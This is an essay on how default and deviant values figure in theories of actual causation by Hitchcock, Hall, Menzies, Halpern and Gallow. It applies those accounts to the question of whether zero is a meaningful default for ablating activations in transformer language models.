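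A small change to the wiring reverses the verdict. Give each wire its own power supply, with both supplies on. The left supply stays on throughout, so we can leave it out of the equations. Let F be 1 if Filipa flips the switch to the left, and let Y be 1 if the right supply is on. Let L and R be 1 if current flows through the left and right wires, and let I be 1 if the lamp is lit:

- F = 1
- Y = 1
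- L = F
- R = Y and not F
- I = L or R

If 0 is the default value of every variable, then by default nobody flips the switch, the right supply is off, no current flows, and the lamp is dark. In fact, current flows through the left wire (L = 1) but not the right (R = 0), and the lamp is lit (I = 1). If we turn the right supply off by setting Y to 0, the other variables keep their actual values, because no current was flowing through the right wire. Every variable then has its actual value or its default, so this is a reduction. If we also set F to 0, neither wire carries current and the lamp is dark. On Hall's account, Filipa's flip is therefore a cause of the light.

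This seems wrong to anyone who agreed that Filipa deserved no credit in the original story. Both wires were live, and the switch only determined which of them lit the lamp. The number of power supplies does not seem relevant.

A defender of Hall could accept the verdict and describe the right supply as a preempted backup. This reply has some merit because the equations and default values are the same as in the preemption diagram, with the flip as C and the right supply as A. Anyone who counts C as a cause but not the flip must therefore find a difference outside the equations, actual values and defaults of these variables. Hall added defaults because two situations with the same equations could differ in their causes, and the same problem arises here even with defaults included.

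Hall's account did not become standard. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), Halpern leaves it out of his comparison with other theories because Hitchcock had found "a number of serious problems" with it. The general approach has lasted longer and appears in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025), which defines a cause as something the effect depends on in at least one "structural simplification" of the model, although its argument for this definition starts from the question of what causal claims contribute to learning a causal model.

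### Gallow's process tracing

Gallow's *How to Trace a Causal Process* keeps the distinction between default and deviant values but doesn't use reductions. We start with a cause and follow its consequences forward, one equation at a time, without removing other events. A consequence is a pair of values for a variable, its actual value and the alternative it would change to. The consequence is deviant if the alternative is more of a default than the actual value, and default otherwise.

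Gallow's account relies mainly on three rules. First, we must include every deviant consequence we reach, but we may leave out default ones. Second, when a variable has several parents in the process, we must change all of them together to see whether the variable changes. Third, once we include a default consequence, we must include everything that follows from it, until the paths rejoin in a single deviant consequence. The starting event is a cause if we can reach the effect by these rules without relying on any unnecessary starting events.

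In the preemption diagram, we first change C from firing to dormant. D would then become dormant too, and we must include this change because D's firing is a deviant consequence. B would start firing, but we may leave this change out because B's dormancy is a default consequence. With both D and B dormant, E is dormant too, so C is a cause of E's firing.

In the short circuit, C makes both B and D fire. Both consequences are deviant, so we have to include both. Changing B and D to dormant together leaves E dormant. The process stops there, and C is not a cause of E's dormancy.

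Gallow's theory also does not count Filipa's flip as a cause, even with separate power supplies, if the model has a variable for the switch's position. Neither position is more of a default than the other, so the switch being on the left is a default consequence of the flip. Once we include it, we must follow its effects on both wires. The left wire loses its current, the right wire gains one, and the lamp stays lit. Without that variable, we could ignore the right wire, and the flip would count as a cause again.

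Gallow discusses another pair of stories that shows how much can depend on one variable. In both, a large sum of money burns.

In a coordination game, two players each have a switch, and the money is safe if the switches point the same way. The switches start out pointing different ways. Fozzie flips his to save the money. Harry, who wants an explosion, sees this and flips his own, so the switches differ again and the money burns. Fozzie's flip doesn't seem to have caused the money to burn, since it would also have burned if he had done nothing.

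In the other story, Kermit and Miss Piggy can each activate a bomb, and the money burns if exactly one bomb is active. Kermit activates his, so Miss Piggy does nothing, though she would have activated hers if he hadn't. This is an ordinary case of preemption, and Kermit caused the money to burn by activating his bomb.

If we omit the variable for Miss Piggy's bomb, the two stories have the same equations, actual values and defaults. If we include it, we can treat her bomb's inactivity as a default consequence and leave it out of the process, which makes Kermit's flip a cause. We can't leave anything out of the process this way in Fozzie's story, because Harry's flip is deviant and we have to include it.

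In earlier work, Gallow wanted a theory whose verdicts would never change when a modeller added or removed an intermediate variable with one parent and one child. Gallow gave up that requirement because of the Kermit and Fozzie stories. In the later theory, adding such a variable can reveal new causes but never overturns an earlier finding that something was a cause.

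## How does Menzies define a cause as a departure from the normal course?

Peter Menzies starts from what normally happens, which can include a lot of activity, whereas Hitchcock and Hall start from what a system would do if nothing acted on it. Bebb (2021), in *A New Normal for Accounts of Causation*, traces Menzies's approach to the legal theorists Hart and Honoré, for whom a cause is something that interferes with the normal course of events.

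### Default models

Menzies (2002) argued in *Causal Models, Token-Causation and Processes* that natural changes to Judea Pearl's theory of token causation would protect it from some counterexamples. In *Causation in context*, Menzies (2007) then defined making a difference in terms of a default causal model. To build one, we set every exogenous variable to its default value, even if its actual value is different, and use the equations to calculate the other variables. The result is a default world, in which the system follows its normal course.

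We then set one variable, X, to its actual value and leave the rest of the default model alone. X's actual value makes a difference to Y's if both variables had values in the default world that differ from their actual ones, and setting X to its actual value also gives Y its actual value. Menzies's test therefore adds the supposed cause to the normal course, whereas the usual test for counterfactual dependence removes it from what actually happened.

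Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, so Billy's rock passes through empty air. Let S and B be 1 if Suzy and Billy throw, SH and BH be 1 if their rocks hit the bottle, and D be 1 if the bottle breaks. S and B are exogenous, and the other equations are:

- SH = S
- BH = B and not SH
- D = SH or BH

By default, nobody throws.

| | S | B | SH | BH | D |
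|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Default world | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Default world with S = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Default world with B = 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the actual situation, the bottle's breaking doesn't depend on Suzy's throw, because Billy's rock would have broken it anyway. In the default model, Billy doesn't throw, so the bottle breaks if Suzy throws and stays whole if she doesn't.

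The last row gives the same result for Billy, so making a difference in the default model is not enough for token causation. We also need to check whether the process leading to the effect took place. In the last row, Billy's rock hits the bottle, which did not actually happen. In the row above, every variable has either its actual value or its default value, as in Hall's reductions. If we require this of every variable in the model, Suzy's throw counts as a cause and Billy's does not.

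A default model needs default values only for the exogenous variables, because the equations determine the rest. In a neural network, the exogenous variables are the inputs, so choosing one default input would give every activation a default value.

The result depends heavily on which input we choose. For example, when the small network that outputs the larger of two numbers has an actual input of (5, 3), the hidden neuron Y₁ is 2 and the output is 5.

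| Default input | Default Y₁ | Default output | Output with Y₁ set to 2 | Does Y₁ make a difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 0 | 4 | 5 | Yes |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | No, because the actual output was 5 |
| (6, 4) | 2 | 6 | 6 | No, because Y₁ is at its default |

The middle row shows a difficulty with continuous variables. Y₁ changes the output, but not to the actual value of 5, which the definition requires. The first default input gives exactly 5 only because its two numbers have the same sum as the actual ones. We could relax the definition to accept any change in the output, but then we would have to decide how large a change is enough, a question Hitchcock left open.

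### When the normal course is activity

In an experiment by Knobe and Fraser, which Halpern and Hitchcock discuss, a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk. Assistants are allowed to take pens, but professors are supposed to buy their own. No pens are left when the receptionist needs to write down an important message. Participants agreed that the professor caused the problem, with an average rating of 2.2 on a scale from −3 to +3, but tended to disagree that the assistant caused it.

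Menzies's definition matches these answers if the normal course is that the assistant takes a pen and the professor doesn't. No problem arises in this default world. Adding the professor's act creates a problem, so that act makes a difference. The assistant's act can't make a difference, because it already happens in the default world.

Menzies can also treat inaction as a departure from the normal course. In Bebb's example, a gardener fails to water some flowers and they wilt. The flowers would have survived if either the gardener or the Queen had watered them. In the normal course, the gardener waters them and the Queen doesn't, so Menzies counts only the gardener's omission as a cause. Hitchcock's rules of thumb would instead make inaction the default for both people.

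Fischer gives other reasons not to equate defaults with absences. Living people breathe more often than not, and the law can require us to help someone whose life is in danger. A default can also be an absence, as with a working smoke detector, which is normally silent.

Machines that normally run raise a different problem. Suppose a hospital's main generator normally runs, and a backup starts if it fails. Let M be 1 if the main generator runs, B be 1 if the backup runs, and L be 1 if the lights are on. M is exogenous with a default of 1, and the other equations are B = not M and L = M or B. One night, the main generator fails.

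| | M | B | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Default world | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Default world with B = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The main generator's failure makes a difference to the backup, which is off in the default world and on in the actual one. This seems right. But the backup makes no difference to the lights, which are on in both worlds, although most people would say that it kept them on that night. Under the 2007 definition, nothing can make a difference to an outcome that has its default value.

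We can recover the ordinary verdict by changing the system under study. If the system is a hospital whose main generator has already failed, we can drop M and write L = B, with "off" as the backup's default. The backup then makes the difference between light and darkness. Both models describe the same night correctly, but the first suits an engineer investigating why the backup started, and the second suits a manager asking why the operating theatre still had light.

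### Two kinds of counterfactual

Menzies later stated the theory without default models. Bebb sets out a 2011 version, in which a state *c* causes a separate state *e* if and only if two counterfactuals are true:

- If *c* were to obtain, *e* would obtain.
- If *c* were not to obtain, *e* would not obtain.

The first must be a deviant counterfactual, meaning that *c* occurs only through an intervention from outside the system. The second must be a default counterfactual, meaning that *c* does not occur in the normal course, without intervention. A cause must therefore be a departure from the normal course as well as something the effect depends on.

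To evaluate a counterfactual, we consider possible worlds that match the actual world until shortly before the time in question. They then depart from its norms only as far as needed to make the "if" clause true, and follow those norms afterwards. The norms therefore help determine what would have happened.

The professor's act passes both tests. If the professor takes a pen, the assistant takes one too, as usual, and the problem occurs. If the professor doesn't take one, a pen is left and there is no problem. Menzies excludes the assistant's act because he holds that it fails the first test. In the relevant world, the assistant takes a pen but the professor obeys the rule, so the problem doesn't occur.

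Bebb points out that this depends on timing. If the professor took a pen well before the assistant did, the professor's act belongs to the history we have to hold fixed, and the problem would occur after all. The assistant's act would still not count as a cause, because it is part of the normal course and needs no intervention, but that is a different reason from the one Menzies gives.

Bebb also finds it unclear whether the normal course would include the assistant leaving the pens alone, since that would break no rule. Rules can permit several actions without making any one of them the default.

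### Where the defaults come from

For Menzies, a default belongs to a system of a certain kind, and the context of the inquiry determines which kind we are considering. Our expectations about such systems fix their normal course. For people and institutions, these expectations may include rules about what someone ought to do. Statham's *Causes as deviations from actual standards* combines Menzies's theory with Sarah McGrath's definition of "normal", on which an event is normal if it meets certain standards that are actually in force. These standards may be descriptive or normative.

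The same factor can therefore be a cause in one setting and a background condition in another. When someone lights a match and starts a fire, we usually treat the oxygen in the air as a background condition. Halpern and Hitchcock contrast this with a fire in a laboratory chamber that normally contains no oxygen, where we would be willing to call the presence of oxygen a cause.

This freedom is open to the objection that Livengood and colleagues raised against Hitchcock, that a modeller can choose defaults to get the verdict they want. Fischer reports that Blanchard and Schaffer would rather leave far-fetched values, such as the Queen watering the flowers, out of the model. Fischer replies that judging which values are far-fetched requires much the same ideas about normality. If those ideas are unclear, it is better to keep them in a separate list of defaults than to let them affect the choice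 of variables.

I think the reply succeeds against Blanchard and Schaffer's alternative, but it still leaves us free to choose between accurate models. In the hospital example, switching from one accurate model to another reversed the verdict on the backup generator.

### An ordering instead of a two-way split

Halpern and Hitchcock rank whole situations by normality, which allows finer distinctions than splitting values into default and deviant. They call the ranking a partial preorder, which means that every situation is at least as normal as itself, and that if A is at least as normal as B, and B is at least as normal as C, then A is at least as normal as C. Two situations can also be incomparable, which is different from being equally normal.

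They suggest a rough rule for building the ranking. One situation is more normal than another if at least one variable has a more typical value in it and none has a less typical value. If some variables have more typical values and others have less typical ones, the two situations are incomparable unless there is a special reason to rank them.

In one example, Assassin decides not to poison the coffee, but Bodyguard adds an antidote anyway. The antidote could have saved Victim only if there had been poison, so counting it as a cause of Victim's survival would require considering a situation with poison and no antidote. That situation is more typical than what happened in one respect and less typical in another, so the two are incomparable. Since the situation isn't at least as normal as what happened, it can't be used to show that the antidote was a cause.

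The ranking also makes causation a matter of degree. A witness is a counterfactual situation that shows that the effect depends on the supposed cause, and a cause is graded by how normal its most normal witness is. The witness for the professor's act, in which only the assistant takes a pen, is more normal than the witness for the assistant's act, in which only the professor takes one. The professor's act is therefore the better cause.

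This comparison between candidate causes can explain a result that Menzies's default model can't. Halpern and Hitchcock report that Sytsma, Livengood and Rose repeated the experiment, using a scale from 1 to 7. When only assistants were allowed to take pens, participants gave the professor an average of 4.05 and the assistant 2.51. When the professor was allowed to take pens too, the ratings were 3.0 and 3.53. The assistant's rating rose although the assistant did the same permitted thing in both versions. If people compare candidate causes, the assistant can seem more of a cause because the professor seems less of one.

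In Halpern and Hitchcock's account, the equations alone determine which counterfactuals are true, and the ranking determines which of them are relevant. In Menzies's 2011 version, norms affect both truth and relevance. Halpern and Hitchcock's separation of the two is easier to apply to a system whose equations we know exactly, because people can disagree about what is normal without disagreeing about the result of any intervention.

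### What an ordering offers for variables with many values

An ordering by typicality allows distinctions that a split into default and deviant does not. In the staged rescue, Halpern and Hitchcock rank the intentions of the friend who adds the poison from most to least typical as 0 (benign), 1 (deceitful) and 2 (murderous). The friend's actual intentions are deceitful. Without the antidote, the friend would add the poison only with murderous intentions, which are less typical, so the relevant witness is not normal enough for the antidote to count as a cause. If we treated 1 and 2 as equally deviant, the witness would be normal enough and the antidote would count.

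Suppose a valley usually gets 60 mm of rain in a month, and amounts further from 60 are less typical. The valley floods whenever it gets more than 150 mm, and one month it gets 200 mm and floods. A month with 60 mm and no flood is more normal than the actual one, so the heavy rain is a cause of the flood. Rainfall is a continuous quantity, but we don't need a sharp boundary between default and deviant amounts, because the most normal witness, the month with 60 mm, gives us a sensible comparison.

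Two limitations remain. If the valley gets exactly 60 mm, no other amount is as normal, so the rain can't be a cause of anything, even though the river's level depends on it. If the valley gets 200 mm, a difference of one millimetre is enough to make the rain a cause of the river's exact level, because 199 mm is slightly more normal and would leave the river slightly lower.

The philosopher Alex Kaiserman proposes a version that keeps a default but derives it from a ranking. The default is a highest-ranked member of a set of mutually incompatible alternatives, and one event causes another if the second wouldn't have occurred had a default occurred instead. In the valley example, the default is 60 mm, and 199 mm plays no role. Someone still has to choose the alternatives and rank them.

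A full ranking can also be very large. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models*, calculate that five binary variables have 32 combinations of values and that there are about 2.6 × 10³⁵ strict orders of those combinations. They propose recording how plausible each value of a variable is, given the values of its parents. These plausibilities need not be probabilities, and some may be incomparable. To save more space, we can assume that variables typically obey the equations and list only the exceptions.

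A variable's typical value can then depend on other variables, as it often does in practice. A high river is unusual in general but normal after heavy rain. A continuous variable would need a formula instead of a table, and we would still have to justify it.

### Can a normal event be the stronger cause?

Bebb describes a 2017 theory by Icard, Kominsky and Knobe that uses probabilities to represent normality. It measures the causal strength of an event *C* as

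$$\text{strength}(C) = P(\text{not } C) \times N + P(C) \times S$$

*N* is 1 if the effect would not have happened without *C*, and 0 otherwise. *S* measures how reliably *C* would produce the effect if other conditions varied. Normal events have a higher probability than abnormal ones.

Suppose two colleagues arrive at an office at nine and set off a motion detector. One is supposed to be there and the other is not. For illustration, Bebb gives the permitted arrival a probability of 0.8 and the forbidden one 0.1.

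| | Forbidden arrival | Permitted arrival |
|---|---|---|
| The detector needs both people | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28 |
| Either person is enough | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 |

The abnormal arrival is the stronger cause when the detector needs both people, as in the story about the pens, but the normal arrival is stronger when either person is enough. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe tested this prediction, and participants' judgments confirmed it. The theory doesn't settle whether these judgments are correct or biased. But they count against "causes are departures from the normal course" as a general description of how people judge causes, because which arrival people judge to be the stronger cause depends on how the two combine.

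### Hitchcock, Hall and Menzies compared

| | What fixes the default? | Can it change with history or purpose? | Do only deviations count as causes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchcock | What we would expect without intervening causes, according to a scientific or folk theory | History: yes, for inertial variables. Purpose: yes, through the level of analysis | No. A default can cause another default, but defaults alone can't produce a deviation in a self-contained network |
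| Hall | What the system would do if nothing acted on it | History: yes, if the undisturbed behaviour depends on an earlier state. Purpose: only through what we count as interference | Yes. The cause and the effect must both be events that occur |
| Menzies | The normal course for the kind of system under study, sometimes including norms | History: yes, if past events change which system we consider. Purpose: yes | Yes, in the 2007 definition, but a deviation can be a failure to act |

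## What would make an activation value a default?

Hitchcock, Hall and Menzies wrote about poisonings, particles and wilting flowers, where it is fairly easy to imagine nothing happening. In a neural network there are only numbers and equations to go on, and researchers disagree about whether zero, the obvious candidate, is a default. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation for its main experiments but shares the common view that zero is arbitrary. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) instead hypothesizes that neurons have a "default-mode" activation, typically zero, and depart from it in proportion to the features they detect.

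We can make the disagreement more precise by turning the three philosophical accounts into four tests. Derivations below without a named source are the author's own.

### Four tests

| Test | Based on | A value passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Rest | Hitchcock | the variable takes it when all its inputs are at rest |
| Persistence | Hall | a system with every cell in this state stays in it |
| Inertia | Hitchcock | it is the value the variable had just before |
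| Normal course | Menzies | the variable takes it when the system does what it usually does, or what its training prepared it to do |

The rest test uses Hitchcock's Principle of Sufficient Reason, which holds that defaults alone can't produce a deviation. Hitchcock quotes a similar idea from John Stuart Mill: "From nothing, from a mere negation, no consequences can proceed."

The rest test alone is very permissive. We can choose any input to the small network that outputs the larger of two numbers, run the network, and declare the resulting values to be the defaults, as in Menzies's default world. Each variable then takes its default whenever its parents do, because we calculated the defaults that way. The test can show whether a set of defaults is consistent, but we need some other reason to choose the input.

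The persistence test is stricter. Hall asked what a system would do if nothing acted on it. For a system made of similar cells, we can avoid the causal phrase "acted on" by putting every cell in the same state and checking whether the rules keep it there. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of live and dead cells in which a dead cell comes to life only if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell dies if more than three are. "Dead" passes the test because an entirely dead grid stays dead, while "alive" fails because an entirely live grid dies in one step.

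Some systems have several states that persist. If each cell in a grid takes the average of its neighbours, a grid of 4s stays at 4 and a grid of 7s stays at 7. In a transformer, the closest equivalents of cells are the residual streams, which have one vector for each token at each layer. A state of the streams persists if no layer changes it.

The inertia test applies only to a variable whose equation includes its own earlier value. The residual stream qualifies, but an MLP neuron doesn't, because the network computes its value from scratch for every token.

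The normal-course test can be based on what a network usually does or on what training prepared it to do. The first version is statistical, so the default might be an average. But an average may be a value that never occurs. For example, the mean of 3 used earlier to ablate Y₁ is not its value on any of the three reference inputs. The second version is harder to turn into a number, because training mostly rewards good outputs without specifying which activations should produce them.

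### Zero in a single neuron

If a neuron's input vector is all zeros, its weights contribute nothing and its output is φ(b), the activation function applied to the bias. Zero passes the rest test only if φ(b) = 0.

How often an activation is exactly zero depends on the activation function. ReLU(b) is zero whenever the input b is at most 0. GELU(b) is b × Φ(b), where Φ(b) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below b. That probability is never zero, so GELU(b) is zero only when b is exactly 0. The same is true of SiLU(b) = b / (1 + e<sup>−b</sup>), another smooth function common in language models.

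| Bias | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.19 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

A neuron's learned bias is almost never exactly 0. With ReLU, an activation of zero can still qualify as the default for just about any negative bias, but with GELU or SiLU it almost never does.

The normalisation layer causes a further problem. Standard LayerNorm ends by adding a learned vector, β:

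$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mathrm{mean}(x)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(x) + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

Here γ is a learned vector of scales, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If x is zero, the fraction is zero and the result is β. The neuron outputs φ(w·β + b), so even a neuron with no bias can be active when the stream is zero. Any other vector whose entries are all equal also gives β, so zero isn't special to LayerNorm.

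### A transformer that stays at zero

Many newer language models have a different design, with no additive biases and two changed components. The first is RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) writes it in the form that practical models use:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\mathrm{mean}(x^2) + \epsilon}}$$

The second is SwiGLU, an MLP in which each neuron multiplies two numbers computed from the same input. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) gives the formula for a bias-free model in the style of Meta's Llama:

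$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\,[\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x]$$

Now set the residual stream to zero at every token and follow one layer through.

- RMSNorm divides zero by √ε, which gives zero. Without ε, as in the simplified formula in *When Parts Are Greater Than Sums* (2024), the result would be 0/0 and the network would have no defined output.
- Each attention head multiplies zero vectors by matrices to get its queries, keys and values, so all three are zero. The queries and keys determine how much weight each earlier token receives, and the values are the vectors that the head averages. Every score is then 0 and every visible token gets the same weight. The head writes zero, because an average of zero vectors is zero.
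- In the MLP, both factors are zero, and so is the write.

The stream is still zero, so every later layer also receives zero. The final RMSNorm then outputs zero, and the output matrix gives every possible next token a score of 0, so all tokens are equally probable. In a model with a vocabulary of 50,280 tokens, each has a probability of about 0.00002.

So zero passes both tests in such a network. Each vector is zero when the vectors it depends on are zero, and the whole set of streams stays at zero. The exception is the attention weights, which can't all be zero because they sum to one.

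A known result about simpler networks uses the same basic fact. *Linear Independence of Generalized Neurons and Related Functions* (2024) considers networks without biases whose activation function is zero at zero. If a hidden neuron in such a network has the same output on every input, that output must be zero.

The two tests can give different answers in other networks. Suppose two neurons each output 1 when the stream is zero, and their writes are exact opposites. The writes cancel, so zero persists as a state of the stream, but it is not the rest value of either neuron.

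### Which real models fit?

In the models below, one design choice usually settles the matter.

| Model | Relevant design | Does a zero stream stay zero? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | LayerNorm, biases in attention | No |
| Qwen2.5 | RMSNorm, biases in attention | No |
| gpt-oss | Biases in attention | No |
| Llama 3.2 | RMSNorm, SwiGLU, no biases | Yes |
| Qwen3 | As Qwen2.5, but without the attention biases | Yes |
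| OLMo 2 | No biases, RMSNorm after each block | Yes |
| Open-1B | No biases, extra RMSNorm on the embeddings | Yes |

*Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) lists attention biases in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 but none in Llama 3.2. When the residual stream is zero, only the value bias affects a head's output. Every token's value vector equals that bias, and so does their weighted average, because the attention weights sum to one. The head therefore outputs the same non-zero vector whatever its attention weights are.

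*Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss models also have biases of this kind. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each head also has a learned term in the denominator of its attention weights, which lets it attend to no token. That term alone would leave an average of zero unchanged, because it can only shrink the average.

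The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes removing the attention bias used in earlier Qwen models and normalising queries and keys instead, to keep training stable. The added normalisation maps zero to zero. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that normalises each block's output rather than its input, and this arrangement also maps zero to zero. Open-1B does the same, and *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) gives its full equations.

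The stream can stay at zero even in a model with a bias, as long as the bias never reaches the stream. *HobbyLM* (2026) describes a model with several experts, where the router's bias affects only which experts are selected. Every expert is a SwiGLU network, so any expert the router selects writes zero. A bias in the final layer also leaves the stream at zero, but it makes the output probabilities unequal. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, mention two older models with such a bias, GPT-J and Phi-2.

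The bias-free design is widespread. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) names Llama and Google's Gemma as examples. Türkoğlu's *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined the code of 164 language-model architectures in a public library and found that 47 reuse parts of Llama's. Reusing Llama's code doesn't show that a model lacks biases, because attention biases are an option in that code, and Qwen2's code turns them on. Gemma's code uses GELU instead of SiLU in its gate and scales some vectors differently, but zero still maps to zero under both changes.

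The original *OLMo* (2024) paper gives training stability as the reason for removing biases and cites Llama as a precedent. The first *LLaMA* (2023) paper likewise gives stability as the reason for using RMSNorm. Developers didn't remove biases to give zero a meaning, but zero can still be a default, since a particle's laws of motion don't have a purpose either. However, whether zero is a default can change from one model version to the next for unrelated engineering reasons.

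### How far is zero from normal operation?

The zero state is precisely defined in these models, but ordinary text doesn't produce it. The residual stream starts as a token's embedding, and no trained embedding is zero.

Land and Bartolo describe a partial exception. Many vocabularies contain tokens that never appear in the training text. Training often includes weight decay, which gradually shrinks weights. If a model has separate tables for input and output tokens, weight decay can push an unused token's input embedding towards zero. Such embeddings are close to zero in OLMo v1.7, but not in the first version of OLMo, which applied no weight decay. The tokens nearest to the rest state are therefore ones that the network has never learned to handle, and such tokens can cause garbled output or other unwanted behaviour.

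The output at zero is also far from normal, because it gives "the" the same probability as an obscure fragment of computer code. A language model that knew nothing about the context would do best to give common tokens higher probabilities than rare ones. On the normal-course test, the default output would be closer to the overall frequencies of tokens, so this test and the rest test give different defaults.

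Another limit comes from RMSNorm, which enlarges small vectors. The root-mean-square size of a vector is the square root of the average of its squared entries. If the learned scales are all 1, a vector of size s leaves RMSNorm with size

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + \epsilon}}$$

*SiameseNorm* (2026) uses an ε of 0.00001 in a bias-free OLMo-type model, while the Qwen3.5 and OLMo3 configurations in *ArchSpace* (2026) use 0.000001.

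| Size before RMSNorm | Size after, ε = 0.00001 | Size after, ε = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| 0.0001 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the larger ε, a stream of size 0.01 comes out at about 0.95, close to the size of any ordinary input. A stream of zero stays at zero. Downstream components therefore receive almost the same size of input from a very faint stream as from a strong one, unless the faint stream is smaller than a few thousandths.

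Normal streams are far outside that range. *Shared relations, specific choices* measured the size of the stream just before the final normalisation and found 22.0 in GPT-2, 8.9 in Qwen2.5 and 0.70 in Llama 3.2. In Open-1B, the extra normalisation enlarges a small embedding before it reaches the first layer.

A zero stream is comparable to a pencil balanced on its tip. The pencil stays there if nothing touches it, but we wouldn't call that its default position, because the slightest push makes it fall. Hall's test doesn't distinguish a balanced pencil from one lying flat. Whether a small disturbance to a zero stream grows from layer to layer depends on the learned weights, but RMSNorm multiplies the smallest vectors by about 316 with the larger ε and by 1,000 with the smaller one.

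This limit applies mainly to the network as a whole. Zeroing one attention head's output leaves the residual stream close to its usual size, so the normalisation behaves much as before. But the calculation then gives less support for ablating that head to zero, because it shows only that zero is stable when everything else is also zero.

### The shift argument

There is a more general objection to treating zero as a default. Suppose a neuron outputs n, and a neuron in the next layer receives v × n plus a bias b. We can add a constant c to the first neuron's output and subtract c × v from the bias:

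$$v(n + c) + (b - cv) = vn + b$$

Suppose we add a constant c to the activation of neuron n and adjust the bias of every neuron that n feeds into to compensate. Those neurons receive the same total input as before, so the rewritten network gives the same output as the original on every input. But setting n to zero in the rewritten network has the same effect as setting it to −c in the original.

In the small network, add 3 to Y₁. The output gives Y₁ a weight of ½, so we subtract 1.5 there:

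- Y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 3
- Z = ½(x₁ + x₂ + Y₁ + Y₂) − 1.5

On the input (5, 3), Y₁ is now 5 instead of 2, and the output is still 5.

| Ablation of Y₁ | Output of the original network | Output of the shifted network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| Zero | 4 | 2.5 |
| Mean | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Resample, from (10, 3) | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Shifting the activations by 3 doesn't change the result of mean ablation, because the mean shifts by 3 too. The same is true of replacing an activation with its value from another run. The result of zero ablation does change, because zero stays fixed while the activations shift. If the shift were −2 instead of 3, Y₁ would already be 0 on this input, and zeroing it would have no effect. By choosing the shift, we can make zero ablation give almost any result without changing the function the network computes.

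This is the continuous version of the relabelling that made Hall's two neuron diagrams match. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) did something similar with inputs. They trained a network on images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the first layer's biases to compensate. The original and adjusted networks had the same weights and made the same predictions, with an accuracy of 98.3%.

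Kindermans and colleagues applied integrated gradients, a method that scores each pixel's contribution relative to a baseline image. The two networks got different scores with an all-zero baseline, but matching scores with a black image, meaning one filled with the lowest pixel value in the data. When they shifted the pixels by a checkerboard pattern instead of a single number, the scores differed with the black baseline too. A baseline that used a separate average for each pixel would have kept the scores matched under both shifts, for the same reason that such shifts don't affect mean ablation.

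### Can the activation function single out a value?

One reply is that the shifted network isn't an ordinary ReLU network. An ordinary ReLU neuron has a minimum output of 0, and no choice of weights and bias will raise that minimum to 3. If the kind of network is part of what we are describing, the activation function sets 0 apart from other values, and the shifted network is a different kind from the one we are describing.

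A proof in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021) shows where the reply applies. The proof moves a neuron's bias into the next layer's biases without changing what the network computes. Each neuron outputs its weighted input plus its bias, so the rewritten neuron is still of the same kind. The paper notes that the step relies on this and may not work with other activation functions. If the activation function doesn't treat any value differently from the rest, nothing in the neuron distinguishes zero from other values.

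Bias-free models resist the shift for another reason, since they have no bias in the next layer to absorb it.

A defender of zero can also appeal to deletion. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) points out that fixing a neuron at any constant is equivalent to removing it and adjusting the next layer's biases. Zero is the only constant that needs no adjustment, so zero ablation deletes the neuron and changes nothing else, which is a natural reading of "without the neuron". But deleting Y₁ gives 4 in the original network and 2.5 in the shifted one, so the argument works only if the first reply has already ruled out the shifted network.

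I think the reply succeeds for ReLU, but as a defense of the neuron's lowest state rather than the number 0. In the shifted network, that state has the value 3, and setting Y₁ to 3 gives an output of 4, as setting it to 0 did in the original. The rest value likewise shifts from φ(b) to φ(b) + c. The shift argument therefore refutes the claim that zero is a default because it is zero, but not the claim that some state is a default because of how the neuron works.

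The reply is weaker for other activation functions and for attention heads. GELU and SiLU approach 0 for very negative inputs, but their lowest values are below 0. A SwiGLU neuron has no lowest value, because its second factor can be positive or negative, and an attention head's output doesn't pass through an activation function.

### What do later layers treat as neutral?

Even if a neuron's own equation favours zero as the default, the layers that receive its output may not have learned to respond to zero as an absence. Applying the normal-course test to those layers requires experiments.

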